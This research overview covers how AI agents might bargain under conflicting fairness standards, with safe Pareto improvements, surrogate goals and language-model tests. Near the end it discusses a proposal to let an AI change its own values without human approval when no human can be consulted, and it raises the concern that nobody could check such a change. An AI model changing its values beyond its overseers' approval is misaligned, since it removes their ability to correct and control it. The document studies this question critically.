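In 2021, Stastny and colleagues ran an experiment close to the missing one, using small neural networks instead of language models. The agents could not read each other's programs, but each knew both agents' payoffs. The experiment tested what happens when agents meet after their developers have trained them separately, without agreeing on a standard of fairness.

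Stastny and colleagues describe these standards as welfare functions, which score every pair of payoffs, for example by their sum or by the smaller of the two. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the two agents' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. This requirement excludes some efficient outcomes. If two agents can reach either (15, 10) or (1, 11), both outcomes are efficient, but no impartial welfare function prefers the second, which has a smaller total, more inequality and a lower minimum. Impartial welfare functions can still conflict, however. In the concert game, the sum favours Bach and the smaller payoff favours Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues call it "normative disagreement" when developers have trained their agents on conflicting welfare functions.

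### Agents trained towards different standards

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), reports results for a repeated version of the concert game. One training method, a form of tit for tat, gives each agent two policies. The first maximises a chosen welfare function, assuming the other agent cooperates. The second punishes the other agent if it cheats. The table shows average payoffs per round.

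| Standards | Agents trained together | Agents trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total | (3.97, 1.01) | (3.87, 0.97) |
| Both penalise inequality | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| One of each | not tested | (0.00, 0.00) |

Agents with the same standard of fairness did almost as well with strangers as with the partner they had trained with, but agents with different standards kept going to different concerts and got nothing.

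Agents can also develop different standards without being given any. In a second method, each agent learns to increase its own payoff while taking into account how its changes will affect what the other learns. Pairs trained together averaged (2.69, 1.34), which is close to efficient, but across training runs some pairs learned always to choose Bach, some always to choose Stravinsky and some to alternate. When agents from different runs met, they averaged only (1.30, 0.70). But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained by the same method cooperated with agents they had not trained with.

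The second game is a variant of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time on a grid. The agents must step onto one coin together to collect it, and only one agent can collect the other. The total reward is largest if they always collect the shared coin, but this benefits one agent more. A standard that penalises inequality therefore lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin of its own. In the table, a score of 1 means a pair did as well as possible by one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

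| First agent's standard | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mismatched pairings scored 0.12 and 0.92. The low score is probably because each agent held the standard that favoured it. The disadvantaged agent took coins for itself, and the other punished this as cheating. In the reverse pairing, the disadvantaged agent would not have asked for the coins its partner was willing to let it take.

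Stastny and colleagues call the agents labelled "either" norm-adaptive. Such an agent starts with one standard from a list. If the other agent seems to be following a different standard on the list, the adaptive agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. Making one agent adaptive raised the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one.

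### The price of being adaptable

An adaptable agent is easy to exploit because it follows whatever standard an inflexible partner insists on. The earlier draft shows this with a version of the concert game in which the agents first announce which standards they accept. They then follow a standard they both accept, choosing at random if there are two. If they accept no standard in common, they go to different concerts.

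| | Player II accepts only equality | Player II accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player I accepts only the largest total** | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| **Player I accepts either** | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

This is a game of Chicken. Two flexible players do fairly well, but each would do better by becoming inflexible if the other stayed flexible. If player I thinks player II is inflexible with probability q, player I expects 4(1 − q) from being inflexible and 3(1 − q) + 2q from being flexible, so inflexibility is the better choice whenever q is below one third. The threshold is the same for player II. Stastny and colleagues contrast this with a game in which both players have the same interests, where accepting more options does not hurt either player.

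They also prove a limit on how well two agents with different standards can do if neither is exploitable. Suppose that in the four-division example player I holds to the Nash division, (8.4, 2.9), and player II holds to equal gains, (4.1, 4.1). Each uses a policy that would be in equilibrium with a partner who held the same standard. Player I's policy can't let player II get more than 2.9 tickets, whatever player II does, because player II would then have a reason to depart from the Nash division. Likewise, player II's policy can't let player I get more than 4.1. The best they can do is therefore (4.1, 2.9), which is far from efficient but much better than the (0, 0) that programs A and B produced.

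### Accepting an unfair deal if the other side loses too

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had earlier proposed a rule that aims for outcomes of this kind. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts with a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Four rounds of mutual cooperation give (12, 12), and four rounds of mutual defection give (8, 8).

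Suppose you consider (12, 12) fair, but the other agent will cooperate in only three of the four rounds and wants you to cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and the other agent 14. Accepting is better for you than refusing, which would get you 8. But if your code accepts such offers, any agent that reads it will make you one, and none will offer you 12. Yudkowsky concludes that you should refuse.

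Suppose the other agent honestly considers (11, 13) fair. (The 13 is rounded, since with these payoffs it could get at most about 12.7 if you got 11.) Accepting (11, 13) would reward it for holding that view. But you can safely accept (10, 11), because the other agent gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with you. It can safely accept too, because you get less than the 11 it thinks you deserve. Both of you get more than the 8 you would each get from mutual defection.

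Under Yudkowsky's general rule, an agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other agent also gets less than its fair share, where the first agent's notion of fairness determines both shares. The rule does not need a common unit of utility, because it compares each agent's payoff only with other payoffs to the same agent. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has a notion of what is fair, and the rule does not supply one.

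To apply the rule, an agent can prepare a list of offers that starts with the division it considers fair. Each later offer is worse for both agents and more unfair to the agent making it. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The other agent prepares a similar list, and the agents settle where the lists meet. If the lists never meet, both agents end up with the disagreement outcome.

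In the four-division example, suppose each player takes a tenth of a ticket from the other for every ticket it gives up. Player I's list starts with (8.4, 2.9), (7.4, 2.8) and (6.4, 2.7), and continues to (4.4, 2.5) and beyond. Player II's list starts with (4.1, 4.1) and (4.0, 3.1). If we fill in the points between offers, the lists meet at about (3.94, 2.45).

With the lists, a player gains nothing by holding a self-serving idea of fairness. If player I claimed that the utilitarian division, (9.9, 2.1), was fair, the lists would meet at about (3.84, 1.49). Player II would lose almost a whole ticket, but player I would also lose a tenth of a ticket.

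The penalty has to account for the other agent's alternatives. Suppose a buyer demands a low price, and you respond by selling it only half the paperclips it wanted. The buyer could get the same offer from another seller and end up with all the paperclips at the low price, so you would have rewarded its demand instead of discouraging it.

### Giving each agent what the other thinks fair

Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler rule in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Each agent names the division it considers fair, and each then receives the amount that the other agent's division gives it. If player I names the Nash division and player II names equal gains, player I gets 4.1 and player II gets 2.9. Stastny and colleagues later proved that this is the limit for agents that can't be exploited. In *The Commitment Races problem*, one system insists on the Nash solution and the other on the Kalai–Smorodinsky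 solution. Under Armstrong's rule they would get (6.8, 2.9) instead of going to war.

Under this rule, an agent's claim doesn't affect its own payoff, so it neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. Player I could switch its claim from the Nash division to the utilitarian one, which would cut player II's payoff from 2.9 to 2.1 and leave player I's unchanged. A commenter objects that this lets each agent punish the other without losing anything itself. Agents with even a slight desire to harm each other would do so, and an indifferent agent might do it by chance. A small penalty like Yudkowsky's gives them a reason not to.

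An agent that can punish others without losing anything itself could also threaten to do so before the agents name their divisions. One reply is that every procedure has this weakness. Even if a coin toss chose one agent to dictate the outcome, each could promise before the toss to be a kinder dictator in exchange for a favour.

Yudkowsky worries more about agents that give in. Suppose player I doesn't know whether player II holds to equal gains or is a pushover who accepts any division player I calls fair. Against a pushover, claiming (9.9, 2.1) instead of (8.4, 2.9) gains player I 1.5 tickets. The next table shows how common pushovers must be for this exaggeration to benefit player I, for three sizes of penalty. The first row uses Armstrong's rule.

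| Tickets taken from the other player per ticket given up | Result if the claims are Nash and equal gains | Player I's loss from exaggerating | Share of pushovers above which exaggerating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.10, 2.90) | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | (3.94, 2.45) | 0.10 | 6% |
| 0.2 | (3.67, 1.95) | 0.23 | 13% |

A larger penalty discourages exaggeration more, but it also wastes more of the surplus when two agents honestly disagree. A commenter suggests that agents should reduce the penalty towards zero as they get better at verifying each other's decision procedures, and calls punishment for unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation. On this view, transparent agents should end up close to Armstrong's rule. However, they would first have to be confident that few of the agents they meet are pushovers, and reading one opponent's code reveals little about the others.

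### Refusing some of the time

The methods so far require a way to reduce one agent's payoff by a chosen amount. The responder in the ultimatum game can't do this. A proposer offers a division of $10, and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A proposer that expects the responder to accept anything will offer only $1. But *Ultimatum game*, a page on the decision theory of this problem, points out that the proposer has a reason to offer more if it can predict that the responder will refuse low offers.

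A responder that considers 5:5 fair could refuse everything below $5. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends accepting some unfair offers at random instead, a method that comes from Yudkowsky's fiction. Suppose the proposer demands $6 and the responder accepts with probability p. The proposer then gets 6p on average. This is no better than the $5 from a fair offer if

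6p ≤ 5, so p ≤ 5/6.

The responder should therefore accept a $6 demand slightly less than 83% of the time, so that demanding it earns the proposer slightly less than offering an equal split. *Probabilistic Negotiation* uses the same numbers. The table shows the upper limit on the acceptance probability for larger demands.

| Proposer demands | Highest acceptance rate | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
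|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

Under a policy of refusing everything below $5, the responder would get nothing in any of these cases.

When disagreement is worth something to the demanding agent, the acceptance rate has to stay below

p = (F − d) / (D − d),

where D is what that agent would get under its own demand, F is what the responder considers its fair share, and d is what it gets if there is no deal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post had already applied this to the four-round game. If you accept (11, 13) 80% of the time and otherwise both defect, the other agent averages 12, which is your idea of its fair share, and you average 10.4. Both do better than at Yudkowsky's (10, 11). Samin adds that the rate must be slightly below 80%, since otherwise the other agent has nothing to lose by making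 the demand.

Random refusal can be more wasteful than Armstrong's rule. Suppose player I insists on (8.4, 2.9) and player II, who believes in equal gains, accepts with probability just under 4.1/8.4, or about 49%. Their average payoffs are then about (4.1, 1.4). Armstrong's rule also gives player I 4.1 but leaves player II with 2.9, because it lowers only player I's payoff, while random refusal loses the whole deal about half the time.

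When a clash would be very bad for both agents, a small chance of refusal is enough to stop one from profiting by demanding more than its fair share. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and each gets −100 if they crash. Samin takes 2 as the fair payoff because each driver would average that if a coin toss decided who swerves. If the other driver has committed to going straight, you should swerve 97% of the time, so that the other driver averages less than 2. You then average about −4, compared with −1 if you always swerved and −100 if you never did.

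To calculate the rate, an agent must know the other agent's payoffs from the demand, the fair division and disagreement. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about these payoffs not to give in at all. Transparent agents may therefore need to show their utility functions as well as their decision rules. They don't need a common unit, because rescaling the other agent's utility doesn't change the rate.

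The method is also harder to use when the proposer can make another offer after a refusal. A proposer could demand $9, which the responder accepts up to 56% of the time, then offer an equal split if the responder refuses, and average about $7.20. In the discussion of the post, Samin suggests that the responder reject every early offer, explain this policy, and randomise only its response to the proposer's final offer. But a proposer may have a good reason to improve an offer it called final, such as its other options turning out worse than expected. A commenter points out that the responder can't always tell this from a tactic, and that refusing to reopen talks would rule out many useful trades.

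### Does the other agent have to foresee the refusal?

These policies discourage unfair demands only if the other agent expects you to follow them. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this leaves most of the problem unsolved. Such a policy works if almost every capable agent follows it, or if the other agent chooses its demand as a best reply to the policy. DiGiovanni doubts that either condition holds. You refuse to adjust your policy to the other agent's because you don't want it to exploit you, and the other agent may refuse to adjust to yours for the same reason. It may commit to a high demand because it believes most agents will give in.

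In the ultimatum game, even a small chance of meeting a pushover, who accepts any offer, can make deterrence fail. Suppose other responders accept a demand for $9 of the $10 just often enough to leave the proposer with an average of $4.90. A proposer that is sure to meet one of them will offer an equal split. But if it thinks there is more than about a 2.4% chance of meeting a pushover, it does better by demanding $9. To deter a proposer that sees no chance of a pushover, the other responders can accept at most about 56% of such demands. That limit falls to 44% if the proposer puts the chance at 20%, and to 11% if it puts it at 50%. If it puts the chance above 56%, even certain refusal by the others would not deter it. A responder therefore has to set its rate according to what proposers believe, and those beliefs may be wrong.

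Agents may not converge on the same way of bargaining even if they eventually become very capable, because they may commit to one before then, as DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo both argue. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. The best way of bargaining also depends on which other agents one is likely to meet, and two AI systems with different histories may have learned to deal with different populations.

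DiGiovanni also objects that one agent may refuse to use Yudkowsky's lists, even though both would avoid the worst outcome, without rewarding larger demands, if they both used them. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Clippy expects another, called Friendly, to back down if they don't use the lists. Clippy refuses because it also expects that Friendly, feeling safer, would demand more if Clippy agreed. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but to check this promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Friendly had expected Clippy to refuse.

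Samin responds to the problem of early commitments by proposing that the responder react to a demand in the same way however it came about. Even if the other player is as inflexible as a stone with "Threat" written on it, the responder accepts with the same probability, so an agent gains nothing by making itself inflexible. One commenter objects that a driver would swerve to avoid a real boulder, which gives agents a reason to disguise themselves as natural obstacles. Another adds that agents could send a representative with no authority to negotiate, as companies do with customer service staff. Samin answers that the responder should ask whether someone created the obstacle to influence it. This is not true of a natural boulder, or of a bank that repossesses a house for its own benefit when the owner stops paying the mortgage.

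This answer explains why an agent shouldn't make an unfair demand of another agent it knows follows the policy. It doesn't cover an agent that committed before it knew, which is the case DiGiovanni has in mind. Random refusal still limits the damage in that case, because a proposer that has irrevocably demanded $9 gets a deal more than half the time. It would never get one from a responder that always refused unfair offers. DiGiovanni also expects extreme demands to be less common than fair ones, because fewer agents will accept them. That makes clashes less likely, but an agent that cares little about the harm from conflict might still risk an extreme demand.

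The outcome depends largely on whether the agents read each other's policies before or after they commit. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), the agents have a period in which they can commit, look for information about each other's commitments, or refuse to receive it. The model does not assume that their beliefs are accurate or that they reach an equilibrium. A responder that publishes its refusal policy early may deter a proposer that is still undecided. But either agent can close the channel through which it would learn the other's policy, to show that the other can't influence it.

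## Can agents avoid the cost of conflict without agreeing on a division?

Two agents that disagree about how to divide something fairly may still agree that fighting over it would be wasteful. Suppose two countries are about to go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither country lowers its demands or its chance of getting the territory, and both avoid the damage of war. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this example to explain safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022.

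A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. If p is the pair of programs that the players would otherwise submit, and f(p) is the changed pair, then

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for each player i and every p,

and for some p at least one player does strictly better. An ordinary compromise rarely meets this condition, because it makes a player worse off if that player would have won the dispute.

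### Keeping the demands and changing the payoffs

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, analyze a version of Chicken in which each player can dare (demand the larger share) or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede in the ordinary game.

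Before playing, the two players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their words at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but the players have bound themselves to act on the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game.

| Choices (first player, second player) | Ordinary payoffs | Token game payoffs | What the players do after the token game |
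|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) | Hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | Second player concedes, first pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | (1, 5) | (3, 5) | Second player concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | Second player concedes, first pays it 4 |

The token game replaces every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5, which is halfway between v and 5. This only shifts and rescales each player's utility, so the strategic problem is unchanged. A player who would dare in the ordinary game should still dare in the token game. Each combination of choices is then as likely as before, and none gives either player a lower payoff.

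A coin toss to decide who swerves, by contrast, gives each player 3 on average. If each expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 and refuses the coin toss. Both can still accept the token game, because a player who would have got 5 still gets 5. The argument assumes that nobody chooses an option that is worse whatever the other does, and that people play two games with the same structure in the same way.

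Without payments, a token game can't help in the four-division example. Suppose the players might settle on (6.8, 3.4) or (8.4, 2.9), or might clash. Both divisions are efficient, so a safe improvement has to leave both unchanged. But the token game must also preserve the structure of the original, so it can only rescale each player's payoffs. If a rescaling leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, including those from a clash.

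Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a method that involves an outside buyer. In the same game of Chicken, without the option to concede, the players first sell a security that pays its holder 24 if the token game ends with both daring. If that happens, they choose an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing and pay the 24, so each still ends up with −9. If a buyer expects each player to dare with probability 1/6, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The sale raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to 6, the most they could get. This works in almost any game where the total varies, provided the players can afford the payments and the buyer can't influence their choices. The players split the proceeds equally, which is itself a rule for dividing a surplus, though the surplus is smaller than the one in dispute.

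### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. An AI agent decides for Bob. If Bob makes the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs Alice the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and Alice carries it out, Bob loses nothing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

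Alice has to believe that the agent has the new goal, and the two threats have to be closely matched. If the agent cares equally about both, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob might make the agent slightly more willing to give in to it. But *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that if the harmless threat is easier for Alice to carry out than the original, Bob's bargaining position gets worse. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann regards private information as one of the main obstacles, because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. Agents that can read each other's utility functions would have less trouble with this.

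### Programs that renegotiate after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct safe Pareto improvements from programs that read each other. A player takes any program and wraps it in a four-step renegotiation routine.

1. Check whether the other program also has such a routine. If it doesn't, play the original program.
2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would do to each other.
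3. If the result is inefficient, propose an outcome that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the two proposals match, carry out the proposal. Otherwise, carry out the result of the original programs.

Suppose that in the four-division example, player I's original program demands 8.4 tickets, player II's demands 3.4, and a conflict now costs each player the equivalent of 2 tickets, perhaps in legal fees. The original programs would leave the players with (−2, −2). If both routines propose walking away without a conflict, the players get (0, 0) without either one lowering its demand.

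DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by adding the routine, as long as it believes that when no renegotiation takes place, the other program treats it exactly as it would have treated the original program. Under that assumption, the player gets what its original program would have got if the other program has no routine or the proposals don't match, and at least as much if they do match.

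They consider this a mild assumption, since an opponent gains nothing by punishing a routine that has done it no harm. But the copy-checking programs behind the folk theorems violate it. A player who submits program A and expects to face a copy of it would lose its whole share by adding a renegotiation routine, because the texts would no longer match. The assumption is more plausible for programs that respond to their opponents' behavior rather than their source code.

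### The guaranteed floor

The players still have to propose the same outcome after a clash. If player I proposes (4, 1) and player II proposes (1, 4), they get (−2, −2) again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate it with the disputed territory in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. One country might accept only a lottery based on each side's chance of winning the war, and the other only one with different odds, such as 50–50.

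DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the problem by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players must use the same rule, but they needn't bargain over which one, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule. Each program can also make its set depend on the other program. Otherwise, an outcome that a player added to reach agreement with one opponent might replace a better outcome that another opponent would have accepted.

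The example of two AI assistants choosing between meeting slots worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) shows which outcomes a player can safely add. The first assistant can offer to accept any outcome that gives the second assistant exactly 1 and itself at least 1. The second assistant would do no better with such an outcome than by giving in and meeting in the first slot, so it has no reason to provoke a clash to get one. The second assistant can make the corresponding offer. Only (1, 1) fits both offers, so they meet in the third slot.

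In general, the floor is

(lowest u₁ in any efficient outcome, lowest u₂ in any efficient outcome).

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player weakly prefers a program that makes these offers, and that if both players use one, neither gets less than the floor. The proof needs a second assumption about beliefs, that each player expects its opponent not to withdraw any offers in response, and it assumes that an indifferent player includes the extra offers. The players must commit independently, know each other's payoffs and be able to verify each other's programs, but they needn't correctly predict which programs they will meet. As Macé and colleagues point out, Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness also guarantees the floor if everyone uses it, but Yudkowsky didn't prove that each agent would choose to.

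The value of the floor varies greatly from game to game.

| Game | Payoffs from a clash | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting time | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Concert game | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Four-division example | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Four-division example, where a clash costs each player 2 | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) |

In the four-division example, the efficient edge runs from (0, 5) to (10, 0), so each player's lowest efficient payoff is 0, and the floor guarantees no more than disagreement does. If a clash would lower each player's payoff by 2, the floor prevents that loss, but they still get none of the surplus. The method limits losses from conflict without choosing a division, so two players with incompatible ideas of fairness can end up at (0, 0) when (8.4, 2.9) and (6.8, 3.4) were both available.

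The floor would be much higher if the players could first rule out extreme divisions. If they agreed to consider only the four corners and the points between them, the floor would be (4.1, 2.1). But player I would then give up any chance of more than 9.9 tickets, and player II any chance of more than 4.1, so they would have to bargain over which divisions to exclude.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that further rounds of renegotiation aren't guaranteed to take the players well above the floor, even if every round has to make both players better off. Suppose each player thinks the other will probably eventually concede almost everything if it holds out. Each then does best to concede only a tiny amount per round, and they finish just above the floor. For any margin, however small, some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions leave both players within that margin of the floor. The proof covers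 bargaining problems in which the players can't both get their best payoff. Players with other beliefs may do better, but no general guarantee can be higher than the floor.

### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

Making conflict less harmful could encourage agents to risk it. Suppose player I is sure that player II would accept a demand for 6.8 tickets but is considering 8.4. If a clash would leave player I with −2, the higher demand raises player I's expected payoff only if the chance that player II accepts it is above 85%. With the floor in place, a clash leaves player I with 0, and the threshold falls to 81%. If a clash without the floor would leave player I with −20, the floor would lower the threshold from 94% to 81%, so it increases the temptation more when it prevents more harm.

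A safe Pareto improvement makes both players better off for any given pair of original programs, but this doesn't stop a player from choosing a more aggressive original program because it expects renegotiation. Player II may therefore refuse to take part unless it can see that player I's demand hasn't risen. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two ways to make this condition precise:

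- Participation independence: the agent makes the same demand as it would if the other agent did not take part.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent makes the same demand as it would if it had known in advance that the other agent would not take part.

An agent could meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most agents to renegotiate, but would demand only 50% from an agent it knew wouldn't. It would clash more often with agents that don't renegotiate, and the floor wouldn't protect it in those conflicts. The first condition holds automatically when players commit independently, as in DiGiovanni and colleagues' proof. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

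DiGiovanni also points out that the 2025 construction offers the fallback to any program with a renegotiation routine, even one that has raised its demands, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Offering the fallback only to opponents that haven't done so seems to solve the problem, but nobody has yet worked out the formal details. Even then, an opponent might respond only to whether a program renegotiates at all and ignore the conditions on the offer.

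### A gap in the justification

Oesterheld has pointed out a different gap in the original argument for safe Pareto improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every player prefers the improved game to the one the players would otherwise have told their representatives to play. But this doesn't show that a rational player would choose the improved game, because the player could give its representative some third instruction. In Chicken, for example, the first player might prefer the token game to the ordinary game and still do better by sending a representative that always dares.

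DiGiovanni and colleagues narrow the gap by allowing any original program, including one that always dares, and asking whether its owner would want to add renegotiation to it. The answer depends on the assumptions about beliefs. Oesterheld instead suggests adopting a surrogate goal before making any other commitment. The agent that later decides how much to demand really cares about threats to the new goal, so it has no reason to take them lightly.

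### Moving first and shutting out the option

Agents can fail to avoid the cost of conflict if the order of their commitments matters. DiGiovanni and colleagues' proof assumes that agents commit independently, but an agent that moves first might influence the other's choice, as in a commitment race. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the main argument seems to hold without this assumption, but has not yet checked it precisely. A first mover's decision to renegotiate might also reveal private information, such as how much it fears conflict.

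An early commitment could also accidentally rule out renegotiation. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult humans, and thinks this exception would add very little risk. That may be too optimistic, because the AI would have to judge whether a change to its values qualified, with nobody able to check.

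DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. The argument for working on them now is that earlier systems or their developers might make hasty commitments that can't be reversed, and the conflicts could be catastrophic.

### How common are safe improvements, and how hard are they to find?

For each game size from three to nine options per player, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 games with random payoffs and searched each game for several kinds of improvement. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, the players tell their representatives to play part of the game as if its payoffs were different.

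| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Games where both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Altered payoffs for representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements much more common, but in most of the extra games only one player can gain. Payments also lead to more games where the players have to bargain over which improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assumed for this comparison that every outcome of the original game was equally likely and that the players knew it. Real players might have different expectations and misrepresent them. Random games also needn't resemble disputes between real agents, so the percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting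 how often they would help.

Finding an improvement can be difficult in large games. Deciding whether Oesterheld and Conitzer's method can improve a game is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025; AAAI 2026) studies commitments that others can check by watching the game. Players might promise to avoid certain actions, to follow the result of a token game or, if they can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, to act on that. The paper gives efficient algorithms for some of these problems and proves that others are NP-hard or at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Token games are among the easier cases because linear programming can find the best improvement. Even the hard cases are manageable for small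 games, and the 2026 experiments took about 17 hours on a laptop.

### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version of this scenario, it threatens to burn its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it gave in to the ordinary threat before it had that goal.

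The researchers compared a simple prompt, further training, and a three-step procedure that uses a separate conversation for each step. In the three-step procedure, the model decides whether someone is threatening to burn money, rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The researchers also tried training a model to do the rewriting.

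| Method | Matches the response to ordinary threats | Average change in decisions about burning money when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poorly | Just over 5 percentage points |
| Further training | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Almost as well | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column matters because the agent shouldn't start protecting banknotes for their own sake. The three-step procedure gave the best overall results. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats and produced usable answers in only 55 scenarios.

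The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all far behind current systems. Before the researchers adjusted the instructions, even strong models in many cases gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The experiment also tested only the target's behavior, not whether another agent would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats, which is what would protect the owner.

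DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, proposes tests of how newer models reason about these ideas. They would check whether a model makes irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, fails to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help, or misunderstands the concept after reading an explanation. DiGiovanni reports anecdotally that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with substantial background material. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have posted a brief report on their first tests of whether models make commitments that rule out such improvements. They are also building a benchmark, but have very limited capacity for this work. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts,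 and is unsure how much the results will reveal about future systems.
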